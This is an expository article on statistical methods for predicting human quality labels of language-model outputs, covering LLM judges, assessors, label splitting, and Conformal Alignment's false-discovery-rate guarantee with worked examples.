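# Predicting Alignment Scores to Save Human Labels in Model Evaluation, and What It Costs in Certainty

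## What an alignment score is and why evaluators predict it

Model evaluation means checking whether an AI model's outputs meet some standard, such as whether its answers are right, its translations are faithful, or its medical reports are fit for a doctor to use. For many tasks, the standard is human judgment, which is slow and expensive to collect. Evaluators therefore label a sample of outputs by hand, fit a statistical model that predicts the label, and apply it to the outputs that nobody has read.

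A team might have 10,000 answers from a language model, each to a different question, and money for only 500 human judgements. The team wants to know which answers are acceptable and what share of the total they make up. Judging 500 answers gives only a rough estimate of that share and leaves the other 9,500 unread.

The cost of labelling the other 9,500 depends on who has to read them. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) priced the judging of 10,000 machine translations. One pass by professional linguists would cost about $48,920 and take about 3,542 hours. Annotators with good English but no training in translation would cost $6,500 to $6,865, and evaluators built on language models would cost $20 to $1,720. Some human labels are far cheaper. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowd workers labelled TikTok comments for hate speech at about eight cents each.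 At that price the team could buy all 10,000 labels for some $830 and would have little reason to predict any. Other labels take much longer to collect. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupations, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Ten thousand of those would take one person about five years of work.

### Scoring one output

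Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, supply a notation that fits most such tasks. Each item starts from a prompt X, and the model f turns the prompt into an output f(X). The reference E is whatever the evaluator holds the output against: a known correct answer, an expert's own version, a reader's verdict. An alignment function takes the output and the reference and returns a number, the alignment score:

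A = A(f(X), E)

The letter A stands for both the function and the number it returns. The evaluator also fixes a threshold c in advance. An output is aligned if A > c and unaligned if A ≤ c. For the team with 10,000 answers, the simplest choice is to let A be 1 when a human reader accepts the answer and 0 when the reader rejects it, with c = 0.

Gui and colleagues test the idea on trivia questions, where the reference is the answer on file. Their alignment function compares the two texts with ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order. The score A is 1 if ROUGE-L is at least 0.3, and 0 otherwise. "Solar system" against "The Solar System" scores 1. "De Havilland", given as the maker of a Handley-Page aircraft, scores 0. When asked to name the club where Sally Bowles works in the film *Cabaret*, the model answered "Kit Kat Klub", which also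 scores 0 because the reference is "KitKat" and the two share no whole word. Most people would accept that answer, but every method built on these scores treats the alignment function's output as the truth.

In their other task, a model writes a radiology report on a chest X-ray, and E is a radiologist's report on the same scan. A program called CheXbert converts each report into 14 yes-or-no labels, one per type of observation, and A is 1 if at least 12 of the 14 match. A report with two mismatches therefore still scores 1, however serious they are. In one of their examples, the model described the heart outline as substantially enlarged, while the radiologist had found it within normal limits, and the report scored 0. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that CheXbert's score can differ from a human evaluation and suggest using human labels in future work.

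"Alignment" has a narrower meaning in this literature than in most writing on AI safety. Gui and colleagues define it in a footnote as a desired property of an output, which may vary with the context. An output is aligned if it meets a criterion that somebody chose. This doesn't show what values or aims the model has, or whether its next output will be aligned.

Replacing ROUGE-L or CheXbert with a human judge gives a more sensible criterion but not a unique one, because people disagree and their judgements depend on how they are asked. Professionals grading the same work in *GDPval* agreed with one another 71% of the time. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated legal work at three intended levels of quality and had practising lawyers assess it in two ways. When the lawyers compared two pieces and named the better one, their judgements recovered the intended order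 with a mean rank correlation of 0.908 (1 would be perfect). The correlation was only 0.150 when lawyers from the same pool scored each piece against a list of criteria. A predictor fitted to one set of labels would therefore learn something rather different from one fitted to the other. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, assume that human disagreement is absent or that a fixed protocol has already resolved it. Any method that treats A as a single settled number needs the same assumption.

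### Predicted scores and LLM judges

An untested item has an output but no human label, so its alignment score is unknown. Its predicted score, Â, is an estimate based on the prompt, the output, and signals from the model. Gui and colleagues, for instance, have the model answer each question 20 times and measure how similar the answers are, since answers that vary widely suggest that the model is guessing. They fit the predictor on one part of the labelled items (the training split) and measure its errors on the rest (the calibration split).

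The trivia answers above had predicted scores of 0.083 ("de Havilland"), 0.505 ("Kit Kat Klub") and 0.814 ("Solar system"). The order is sensible, but the cutoff in that run was 0.388, so "Kit Kat Klub" scored above it and counted as a wrong selection.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score or compare outputs. Its score is a third quantity, distinct from A and not necessarily a good Â. The team can use the score directly as the prediction or as one of several inputs to a predictor. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026) takes the second approach, using plentiful automated ratings, which may be biased or noisy, to estimate how humans would have rated the same outputs. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), a GPT-5.2 judge agreed with human preferences on 68.34% of comparisons, and a separate classifier predicted which comparisons they would agree on.

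An agreement rate is a poor measure of how useful a judge is. Lee and colleagues consider the extreme case of a judge that marks every response correct. If 95% of the team's answers were acceptable, that judge would agree with the human readers 95% of the time but give no information about which answers to keep.

A score between 0 and 1 also need not behave like a probability. Gui and colleagues asked language models how likely their own answers were to be true. If these ratings were accurate probabilities, keeping only the answers rated 0.9 or higher would hold wrong answers to a tenth of those selected. In the experiments, this rule let through more wrong answers than that target allowed, and it found fewer of the right answers than Gui and colleagues' own method did.

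### Five uses of a predicted score

Evaluators use predicted scores to select outputs, estimate an average, test a failure rate, choose what people label, and replace labels. A predictor can work well for one use and badly for another because each is most affected by a different kind of error.

The team selects outputs when it wants to know which answers are acceptable. Suppose it releases the 200 answers with the highest predicted scores, and 30 of them are unaligned. The false discovery proportion (FDP) of that selection is 30/200, or 15%. The team cannot see this number because nobody has read the 200 answers. A procedure can, however, guarantee a limit on the false discovery rate (FDR) in advance. The FDR is the average FDP over repetitions of the whole exercise with fresh data, counting a run that selects nothing as zero. Four runs with FDPs of 5%, 15%, 7% and 13% average 10%, but so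 does a procedure that selects nothing half the time and is wrong about a fifth of its selections the other half. Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, object that someone with one dataset usually wants to know about that dataset, and controlling the FDR gives no guarantee for it.

A procedure that selects nothing has an FDR of zero, so evaluators also look at power, the expected share of the truly aligned outputs that the procedure selects. If 6,000 of the 10,000 answers are aligned and a run selects 3,000 of those, it has found half. The main error to avoid in selection is a high predicted score on an unaligned output. Predicting every score 0.2 too low does no harm, because the conformal p-value, the usual measure of evidence here, depends only on the order of the scores.

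Estimating an average answers the team's other question. Suppose the readers accept 300 of 500 randomly chosen answers, or 60%. Another random 500 would have given a slightly different figure, and the standard error measures how much such figures typically vary. Here it is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points, ignoring a small correction for drawing from a finite pool. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% confidence interval, from 55.7% to 64.3%. If the team repeated this procedure many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels, or 2,000 instead of 500.

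An evaluator could instead run an LLM judge on all 10,000 answers and report the share that pass. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 30% of the incorrect responses and rejects 10% of the correct ones. If the true share is 60%, such a judge passes 5,400 of the 6,000 acceptable answers and 1,200 of the 4,000 unacceptable ones, so the reported share is 66%. The usual interval around that figure runs from about 65% to 67%, which is much narrower than the readers' interval but excludes the true share. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) describes the general trade-off between averages of human labels, which are unbiased but vary a lot because the labels are few, and averages of automatic scores, which hardly vary but are biased.

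Prediction-powered inference (PPI) averages the predictions and uses the labelled answers to correct that average. The correction removes any constant error, so PPI's usefulness depends on how closely the predictions follow the true scores from item to item. Gao and colleagues point out that even scores that consistently run opposite to human judgement can save labels, because human judgement can still be predicted from them.

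Sometimes a team only needs to know whether the failure rate is below a limit, for example whether fewer than 5% of the answers are unacceptable. How well a judge can test this depends on how often it misses bad answers and how often it flags good ones. False alarms matter a lot when failures are rare. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 answers are bad, and the judge flags all of them along with 5% of the 9,800 good ones. It raises 690 flags, so the raw failure rate is 6.9%, which is over the limit, although the true rate is 2%. A test can allow for this if the team knows the judge's error rates, which it estimates from human labels. Even so, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) found in simulations that such a test beat one using human labels alone only in certain conditions, typically when the judge caught most failures and raised few false alarms.

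Evaluators can also use predictions to choose which answers are most worth having humans read. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a cheap "weak" rater alongside a costly "strong" one. It derives a rule that uses the strong rater more often on items where the weak rater's expected error is large. The benefit therefore depends on how the errors vary across items as well as on their average size. If the weak rater is equally unreliable on every kind of question, choosing items this way is no better than choosing them at random. The team also needs some estimate of where its predictor goes wrong, which is harder to get than the predictions.

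Replacing labels is the most demanding use. The machine's label takes the place of a person's in the dataset, and later users assume it is correct. Suppose 1,000 machine labels include 25 that are too lenient and 25 that are too harsh. The share of acceptable answers is exactly right, but 50 labels are wrong. Both kinds of mistake matter here, whereas in selection an unaligned output does no harm if it is not selected. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) also distinguishes labelling from selection, for more technical reasons. Conformal Alignment is designed to find outputs whose scores exceed a chosen value, and it needs a separate training set to fit its predictor, so it does not carry over directly to labelling.

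The basic versions of all these methods require the labelled answers to be representative of the unlabelled ones. Formally, the answers must be exchangeable, which means that shuffling the labelled and unlabelled ones together leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Suppose four labelled answers and one unlabelled answer are drawn at random from the same pool, with no tied scores. The unlabelled answer then has a one in five chance of having the highest predicted score, the same as any other. This kind of reasoning lets the team use the ranks of labelled answers to infer something about unread ones, without assuming that the predictor is any good. Choosing the 500 answers to label at random from the 10,000 is enough to ensure exchangeability. Labelling the first 500 to arrive may violate it, if the early questions were easier, and labelling the 500 that users complained about certainly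 does. A team that deliberately sends harder answers to its readers also gives up exchangeability, and has to weight each label according to the known chance that its answer would be picked.

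## Fitting the predictor and splitting the labels

Suppose the team has picked its 500 answers at random and its readers have accepted 300 of them. To get predicted scores for the other 9,500, the team randomly divides the labelled answers into a training split and a calibration split. It then computes the same set of numbers, or features, for all 10,000 answers. These features can use only what the team has for every answer: the prompt, the output, and whatever it can learn by querying models again. The team fits a model on the training split that estimates from an answer's features the chance that a reader would accept the answer. It then runs the fitted model on the calibration split and the unread answers.

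The fitted model can be simple. Gui and colleagues mostly used logistic regression, which forms a weighted sum of the features and converts it into a number between 0 and 1. They got similar results from random forests and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees. Producing the features takes most of the work. For trivia questions they used 13 features, 12 of which compare repeated answers to the same question. This requires 19 answers per question beyond the one being evaluated, which would mean 190,000 extra answers for the team.

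### Features from the model's own answers

The exception is self-evaluation, the probability the language model assigns to "true" when Gui and colleagues ask it whether its own answer is true or false.

The other features measure how far the 20 answers agree. Lexical similarity applies ROUGE-L to the answers themselves, with no reference involved. To compare meanings, a separate language model, trained to decide whether one text follows from another or contradicts it, sorts the answers into clusters that mean the same thing. The number of clusters is one feature. Semantic entropy also takes the sizes of the clusters into account:

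SE = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

In the simplest version, pₖ is the share of answers in cluster k. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.20 if 19 of 20 answers agree and 0.69 if the answers split ten and ten. Both cases have two clusters, so the cluster count doesn't distinguish them.

The remaining nine features treat the answers as points in a network, with a link between each pair weighted by their similarity. An answer's degree is the total weight of its links, which is high when the answer resembles most of the others. The eigenvalues of the network's Laplacian matrix (the degrees on the diagonal, minus the link weights) give a graded version of the cluster count, because a network with k separate groups has exactly k eigenvalues equal to zero. Eccentricity measures how far the answers lie from the centre of a space derived from the same matrix. Gui and colleagues compute all three measures with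 three kinds of similarity. Two come from the model that compares meanings, one based on entailment and the other on contradiction. The third is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two answers share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. "Kit Kat Klub" and "the Kit Kat Club" share two words out of five, so their similarity is 0.4.

To find out which features matter, Gui and colleagues refitted the predictor on one feature at a time and compared the power of the resulting selections. For OPT-13B (2022), Jaccard degree and Jaccard eccentricity were the most informative features, and self-evaluation and the number of clusters were the least. The results for LLaMA-2-13B-chat (2023) were similar. When they used all the features together and measured each one's contribution, the number of clusters contributed almost nothing.

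The Jaccard features, which count shared words, did better than the features that compare meanings. On the trivia questions, this may be partly because the alignment score was itself a measure of word overlap. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Jaccard features also did best on the X-ray reports, where the score came from matching medical findings, although their lead was smaller there. Gui and colleagues suggest that the meaning-comparison model may not handle long, complicated reports well.

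Both language models are now outdated, and the ranking of the features may be too. Self-evaluation in particular depends on how well a model can assess its own work. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) tests a wider set of self-ratings, including one for effort, as predictors of failure. Agreement between samples remains a flawed measure even with newer models, because a model that gives the same answer 20 times looks equally certain whether that answer is right or wrong.

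### Assessors

*What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) defines an assessor as an external system that predicts another system's scores. Some assessors work from the prompt alone, before the model has produced anything. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) bars assessors from using the model's outputs, partly to avoid wasting computation on questions the model will predictably fail, but allows them to use the model's internal activations on the prompt.

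Their own baselines use only the text of the prompt, and they predict poorly. For each of 41 language models, they fitted 12 assessors (four ways of turning the question into numbers, each with three kinds of classifier) to predict which questions the model would get right in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They scored the assessors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct item gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Most of the 492 assessors scored close to 0.5, and only a few came near 0.7.

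*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports much better figures. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science, and a 19th feature recorded how hard each question was to guess. A random forest fitted to these ratings predicted the success of 15 language models with an average AUROC of 0.84. The AUROC was 0.79 for the weakest model, 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for o1, the strongest of the 15, so predictability did not fall steadily as models improved. However, o1 is now well behind the frontier.

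Better features explain only part of the gap between the two studies. An assessor using ordinary word embeddings, much like some of those in *PredictaBoard*, also reached 0.80 on the 20 benchmarks. This is probably because the pool mixes very easy and very hard tests, so an assessor can do well by recognising which test a question belongs to. When the researchers withheld whole benchmarks from the fitting, the demand-based assessor fell to 0.75 and the others fell much further. A team whose 10,000 questions are all of one kind should therefore not expect the 0.84 that came from a varied benchmark. It also has no reason to predict from the prompt alone when it already has the outputs.

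### LLM judges as features

An LLM judge can read the output, and a handful of human labels can correct its biases. The simplest correction, used as a baseline in *Human-Residual Steering* (2026), is a linear map from the judge's chosen label to the human labels. In effect, if people give an average of 3.1 to the outputs the judge rates 4, a judge's 4 becomes 3.1. The map can produce only as many different scores as the judge has labels, so thousands of answers end up tied. Using the judge's probability for each label, instead of only its chosen label, breaks most of the ties.

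*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) fitted a logistic regression to those probabilities with a small number of human labels. The regression and the paper's own, more structured models consistently beat the uncorrected judges on accuracy and on how well the stated probabilities matched the human ratings. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) has a judge score several traits of a text and feeds the scores, with their squares and products, into a regression. It then matches percentiles, so that a text at the 70th percentile of the regression's output gets the 70th-percentile human score. The paper calls the human labels used in these steps a calibration set, but they are training labels because they are used to fit the predictor. Setting a cutoff would require new labels.

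*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) instead predicts the chance that a particular judge's score will fall within a set distance of an expert's. This is closer to what a team needs when deciding which answers to send to people, but it takes more work because it fits a separate model for every combination of judge, task and criterion.

How much a judge contributes varies a lot between tasks. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a judge's scores correlated at 0.575 with the average of three human raters on image generation, but at only 0.171 on outreach and 0.156 on making up acronyms. Overall, the judge agreed with the raters about as well as they agreed with one another. Some of the gap between these correlations and a perfect one is therefore due to noise in the human labels, which no feature could predict.

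### Why the training labels cannot set the cutoff

Using the same 500 labels to fit the predictor and to choose a cutoff can make an unsafe cutoff look safe. Suppose a very flexible predictor memorises its training data, so that all 200 rejected answers get scores near 0. On new answers it does worse, and a quarter of the unacceptable ones score above 0.6. The team checks a cutoff of 0.6 against its labels, finds no rejected answer above it, and concludes that the rule is safe. If 3,800 of the 9,500 unread answers are unacceptable, the rule will accept about 950 of them.

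Few predictors overfit this badly, but the error is usually in the same direction. Fitting pulls each training item's predicted score towards its label, so unaligned training items score lower than comparable new ones would. Too few of them therefore appear above any given cutoff, and the conformal p-value depends on that count.

Averages have a similar problem. In an ordinary logistic regression with an intercept, the errors on the training items add up to zero, so the correction in prediction-powered inference would do nothing if it were computed on those items. The errors also vary less on the training items than on new ones, which makes the confidence interval too narrow.

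Bai and Jin (2024), in *Optimized Conformal Selection*, explain that once a labelled item has helped to fit the predictor, its score may no longer be exchangeable with an untested item's score. They also show that a team can go wrong without fitting anything on the calibration split. If it tries several finished predictors and keeps the one that selects the most items, it favours whichever one happened to look good on those labels. In their experiments, this pushed the FDR far above its bound. Rewriting a judge's prompt until the judge agrees with the labels reuses them in the same way, so those labels belong in the training split too.

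### Keeping a separate calibration split

The standard remedy is to fit the predictor on some of the labels and keep the rest for calibration. The calibration items and the untested items are then in the same position, because neither influenced the predictor. The bound on the FDR therefore holds exactly for any predictor and any number of labels, provided the items are exchangeable. The correction to an average is also unbiased. The drawback is that each label can be used for fitting or for calibration, but not both.

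Gui and colleagues split the labels into three parts: a share γ₁ for tuning the settings used to compute the features, a share γ₂ for fitting the predictor, and the rest for calibration. They recommend a γ₁ of about 0.2 and a γ₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. For the team, this means 100 labels for tuning, 150 to 250 for fitting, and the remaining 150 to 250 for calibration.

The advice comes from trying different splits on trivia questions, reading comprehension and X-ray reports. With 2,000 labels, setting γ₂ to 0.1 or 0.7 usually reduced power or stability only slightly. Both extremes also did worse with 100 labels on the X-ray reports. At that size, a γ₂ of 0.1 leaves ten items to fit a model with about a dozen features, and 0.7 leaves ten items for calibration, which makes the p-values very coarse. The recommended proportions suit a small predictor built from features that need some tuning. A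 team that uses an off-the-shelf judge's score unchanged has nothing to fit and can use every label for calibration.

### Cross-fitting and other ways to reuse labels

Cross-fitting uses every label both to fit predictors and to check them. The team divides its 500 labels into five groups of 100 and fits five predictors, each on the 400 labels outside one group. It then scores each group with the predictor fitted without that group, so no predictor is checked against labels it was fitted on.

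This works well for averages. For each group, the team takes the mean prediction over the unread answers and adds the mean error on that group's 100 labels. This estimate is unbiased because the group's labels were not used to fit its predictor, so the average of the five estimates is also unbiased. The usual confidence interval is an approximation, because any two predictors share 300 of their 400 training labels and the five estimates are therefore not independent. The approximation improves with more labels and with a predictor that changes little when a few labels change.

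Plain cross-fitting loses the exact FDR bound for selection because it scores labelled and unlabelled answers differently, so their scores need not be exchangeable. A labelled answer gets its score from a predictor fitted to 400 labels, while an unlabelled answer gets one from an average of the five predictors or from a new predictor fitted to all 500 labels.

Bai and Jin restore the bound by treating calibration and untested items alike. They add the untested items to the training data, provisionally labelled as unaligned, and score each item with a predictor fitted to all the others. If an untested item is unaligned, its provisional label is correct, and the procedure treats it the same way as an unaligned calibration item. If it is aligned, its label is wrong, but selecting it would not be a false discovery. The wrong labels can make the predictor less accurate, but the guarantee still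 holds.

This method needs one fit for every calibration item and every untested item. If the team used all 500 labels this way, it would need 10,000 fits. The random forest in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* took four seconds to train, and at that speed 10,000 fits would take about 11 hours. The same paper's fine-tuned language model took 300 GPU-hours to train once, which is too long to repeat 10,000 times. Bai and Jin also offer a version that needs only one fit.

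Another approach, *ACS* (Gui, Jin and colleagues, 2025), releases the calibration labels gradually. It ranks the calibration and untested items together and discards the least promising one at a time. When a calibration item is discarded, the team can add its label to the training data, refit the predictor and reorder the remaining items. The team can also use any labels that people give to discarded outputs along the way. The process stops when the estimated share of unaligned outputs among the remaining untested items falls to the target. The FDR bound still holds because the reordering doesn't use the labels of the remaining calibration items. In Bai and Jin's comparisons, this approach could be less powerful than theirs.

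### Ranking and calibrated probabilities

A predictor can rank answers correctly and still give the wrong probabilities. Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so about 80% of the answers scored around 0.8 turn out to be aligned. This meaning of "calibrated" is unrelated to the calibration split. Halving every score leaves the order and the AUROC unchanged but makes calibrated probabilities too low. A predictor that scores every answer 0.6 when 60% are aligned is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling answers apart.

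The random forest and fine-tuned language model assessors in *General Scales* both had an average AUROC of 0.84, but the random forest was better calibrated. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed success rates across bands of scores, was 0.01, compared with 0.04 for the language model.

Only the order matters for selection, so the two would be about equally useful. Correcting a judge's score with a logistic regression on that score alone would not help selection either, because the corrected scores keep the same order (or reverse it, if the judge's scores run opposite to people's). Only new information can improve the order, and the conformal procedure doesn't add any. *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026) describes its contribution as "a stopping rule, not a better ranking". In one of its molecule-screening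 settings, 66.1% of the conformal selections were correct, compared with 65.7% when the researchers took the same number from the top of the predictor's list.

AUROC is an imperfect measure even of ranking, because it counts mistakes anywhere in the list, while a strict selection depends mostly on the top. Pacchiardi and colleagues show two pairings of model and assessor where one lets the user keep more answers at 80% accuracy and the other lets the user keep more at 90%. Most of their best pairings kept far fewer answers when the required accuracy rose from 80% to 90%, and above 95% all of them kept almost none.

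To estimate an average score, the team needs predictions that rise and fall roughly in proportion to the true scores. This requires more than correct ranking but less than accurate probabilities. To test a failure rate, the team can convert the predictions into pass-or-fail verdicts at a fixed cutoff and measure the verdicts' error rates on held-out labels, whether or not the predictions are accurate probabilities.

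Probabilities matter most when the team has to decide about individual answers. If an answer's predicted score p is a calibrated probability, its expected squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.09 at p = 0.9, so a team choosing what its annotators should read can send them the answers near 0.5. If the answers scored 0.9 are acceptable only half the time, the annotators will miss the ones that most need reading. Poor calibration has worse consequences when a machine label replaces a human one. A team that accepts every label with a stated confidence of at least 0.95 is relying on that confidence being accurate, unless it has checked the cutoff on labels not used in the fitting.

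## Selecting untested outputs with a bound on wrong selections

The team now has a predicted score for each of its 9,500 unread answers and wants to release the acceptable ones without reading them all. Conformal Alignment, which Gui and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the calibration split to set a score cutoff that few unacceptable answers exceed. The team picks a limit α, such as 10%, and the method keeps the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of released answers that are unacceptable, at or below α. People can review the answers below the cutoff.

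The underlying statistics come from a slightly earlier paper, *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022), on shortlisting job applicants and drug candidates before anyone has measured how good they are. Jin and Candès first showed why a more familiar tool, the conformal prediction set, fails at this. A prediction set lists the outcomes that remain plausible for an item, and 90% sets contain the true outcome at least 90% of the time. They took a collection of molecules screened against HIV, of which only 3% were active, and picked every molecule whose set contained only "active". With 90% sets, about four out of five picks were inactive, and even with 99% sets more than 35% were.

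The sets had the guaranteed coverage only on average over all the molecules. About 90% of the sets contained both "active" and "inactive", so they could not be wrong. Nearly all the errors were among the few sets that contained only "active", which were the ones that mattered. A selection method therefore has to control errors among the items it selects.

### The algorithm

Conformal Alignment has six steps:

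1. Compute the alignment score A of every labelled output.
2. Split the labelled items at random into a training split and a calibration split.
3. Fit the predictor on the training split.
4. Compute the predicted score Â for every calibration item and every untested item.
5. Compute a conformal p-value for every untested item.
6. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the p-values at level α, and release the outputs it selects.

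The last two steps treat selection as a set of hypothesis tests, one for each untested item. The null hypothesis for item j is that its output is unaligned:

Hⱼ: Aⱼ ≤ c

Selecting an output means rejecting its null hypothesis. With n calibration items, the p-value for item j is

pⱼ = (1 + number of calibration items with A ≤ c and Â ≥ Âⱼ) / (n + 1)

The count in the numerator includes only unaligned calibration outputs that scored at least as high as the untested one. A small p-value therefore means that few outputs known to be unaligned scored that high. An untested output that outscores every unaligned calibration output gets the smallest possible p-value, 1/(n + 1).

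The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, ties the p-value cutoff to the number of items selected. A fixed cutoff of 0.10 would not hold the FDR to 10%. Among 100 untested answers, as many as ten unaligned ones could be expected to pass, which would be 10% of the selection if all 100 passed but half of it if only 20 did. The procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m. It then selects the k items with the smallest p-values, or nothing if no k qualifies.

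### The same rule as a cutoff

A higher predicted score never gives a larger p-value, so the selected answers are always the top of the list. Gui and colleagues show that the whole procedure amounts to finding the lowest cutoff t that satisfies

[m / (n + 1)] × [1 + U(t)] / S(t) ≤ α

Here U(t) is the number of unaligned calibration items that score at least t, and S(t) is the number of untested items that do. The left side estimates the unaligned share of the selection. The fraction (1 + U(t))/(n + 1) estimates how often an item is unaligned and scores at least t. Multiplying by m gives the expected number of such items among the untested ones, and dividing by S(t) gives their share of the selection.

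Suppose the team tries this on a batch of 100 unread answers, with 199 calibration items and α = 0.10. At one cutoff, 5 unaligned calibration items and 34 unread answers score high enough. The estimated unaligned share is 100/200 × 6/34, or 0.088, so the cutoff passes. At a lower cutoff, there are 9 unaligned calibration items and 45 unread answers. The estimate rises to 100/200 × 10/45, or 0.111, so this cutoff fails. The p-values give the same results. The 34th smallest p-value is 6/200 = 0.030, within its limit of 0.034, while the 45th is 10/200 = 0.050, above its limit of 0.045.

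If every cutoff below the passing one fails, the team releases 34 answers. The team must check every lower cutoff because the estimate can fall again further down the list. If lowering the cutoff to include the next seven answers after the 45th added no unaligned calibration items, the estimate would drop to 100/200 × 10/52, or 0.096, and the team could release all 52.

The 1 in the numerator prevents very small selections. Even if no unaligned calibration item scores above the cutoff, the estimate in this example is 0.5 divided by the number selected, so the procedure can't select fewer than five answers at α = 0.10. The minimum grows with the number of untested items. If the team applied the method to all 9,500 unread answers with 200 calibration items, the smallest possible selection would be 473 answers at α = 0.10 and 946 at α = 0.05.

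### Why the bound holds for any predictor

Gui and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 states that the FDR is at most α, for any α between 0 and 1, under three conditions:

- Each untested item is exchangeable with the calibration items, given the other untested items.
- No two predicted scores are tied.
- The predictor's scores stay within some finite range.

The theorem doesn't require a large sample, a particular distribution of the data or an accurate predictor.

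The conditions on ties and range are easy to meet. Adding a tiny random number to each score breaks ties. Since only the order of the scores matters, the team can rescale them to between 0 and 1 without changing the result. Exchangeability is the condition that can fail in practice, but the team ensured it by choosing at random which answers to label.

The worked example shows why exchangeability is enough. Suppose we mix one unread answer with the 199 calibration answers, and six of the resulting 200 are unaligned and score above the cutoff. The unread answer is equally likely to be any of the 200, so it has a 6/200, or 3%, chance of being one of those six, and it can be a wrong selection only if it is. With 100 unread answers, the team should expect about three wrong selections among its 34, which is the 8.8% estimated above. The 1 in the formula is there because the team sees five unaligned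 calibration answers above the cutoff, and the unread answer might be a sixth.

This argument assumes a fixed cutoff, but the procedure chooses the cutoff using the same data. The proof handles this by considering one unread answer at a time. If that answer is unaligned and the procedure selects it, swapping it with any of the other five unaligned answers above the cutoff would leave the number of selections unchanged. The equal-chance argument therefore still holds for the chosen cutoff.

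If the procedure selects k of the m unread answers, the Benjamini–Hochberg rule limits the chance that a given unread answer is a wrong selection to αk/m. Each wrong selection adds 1/k to the false discovery proportion (FDP). Each unread answer therefore adds at most αk/m × 1/k = α/m to the FDR, and all m together add at most α.

The bound holds even if the predictor is bad, though a bad predictor usually means that fewer answers are selected. Suppose 40% of the answers are unaligned and the predicted scores are random numbers. Unaligned answers are then spread evenly through the list, so the estimated unaligned share is around 40% at any cutoff that selects many answers. With α = 0.10, the procedure will usually select nothing.

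An experiment in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* shows the same thing with real scores. The researchers compared two confidence scores for deciding which of an image classifier's labels to accept, with a 5% limit on wrong labels. With the classifier's highest class probability as the score, 4.97% of the accepted labels were wrong on average, and the procedure accepted 63.87% of the correct ones. With the energy score, the error was similar, at 4.86%, but the procedure accepted only 11.83% of the correct labels.

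Gui and colleagues derive their theorem from an earlier one by Jin and Candès, by recoding the scores so that every aligned calibration item ranks behind all the unaligned ones. Jin and Candès's theorem is more general because the outcome can be any number and each item can have its own threshold. For example, a doctor could look for patients whose cholesterol next month will be higher than it is today, and an evaluator could hold answers to medical questions to a stricter standard than answers about films. Choosing the thresholds by looking at the calibration data could break the guarantee.

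Jin and Candès also point out that these p-values don't have their usual meaning. An ordinary p-value of 0.03 or less occurs at most 3% of the time when the null hypothesis is true. Here, the 3% limits the chance that an item is unaligned and also has a p-value that low. Suppose 80 of the 200 answers in the mixed group are unaligned. An unaligned answer has a 6 in 80 chance, or 7.5%, of being among the six highest-scoring unaligned answers, which gives it a p-value of 0.03 or less. The FDR bound needs only the weaker property, but a single answer's p-value doesn't measure how strong the evidence is that the answer is aligned.

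### Tests on trivia questions, reading comprehension and X-ray reports

Gui and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. For the first two, the language models OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat each answered 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and 7,700 from CoQA, whose questions are about a given passage. For the third, they fine-tuned a model to write reports on chest X-rays, using 43,300 images from the hospital database MIMIC-CXR, and kept other images for testing.

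In each run, they selected from 500 test items using 100, 500 or 2,000 labelled items. For the main results, they set aside 30% of the labelled items (30, 150 or 600) for calibration. They tried values of α from 0.05 to 0.95 and repeated each experiment 500 times with new random splits, because a single run can't confirm a bound on an average.

The average FDP stayed within α on all three tasks, whether the predictor was a logistic regression, a random forest or XGBoost. For large α it stopped rising, because the procedure was already selecting everything. On the trivia questions it levelled off at about 0.5 for OPT-13B and just under 0.25 for LLaMA-2-13B-chat, roughly each model's share of wrong answers.

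Power differed much more between the models. At α = 0.05, the procedure found about half of LLaMA-2-13B-chat's aligned trivia answers. If about 375 of the 500 test answers were aligned, a typical run would make roughly 190 correct selections and 10 wrong ones. At the same α, the procedure selected almost none of OPT-13B's answers, so its power was close to zero. Gui and colleagues attribute the difference to the stronger model's accuracy, which gives the procedure a clearer signal. Power was lower on the X-ray reports than on the questions. They attribute this to a harder task and a report-writing model fine-tuned on limited data.

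More labels raised power slightly, mainly at small values of α, and made the results vary less between runs. Gui and colleagues conclude that a few hundred labelled items are enough. A hundred can be too few because the procedure has a minimum selection size. With 30 calibration items, 500 test items and α = 0.05, it must select at least 323 of the 500 or none. With 600 calibration items, it can select as few as 17.

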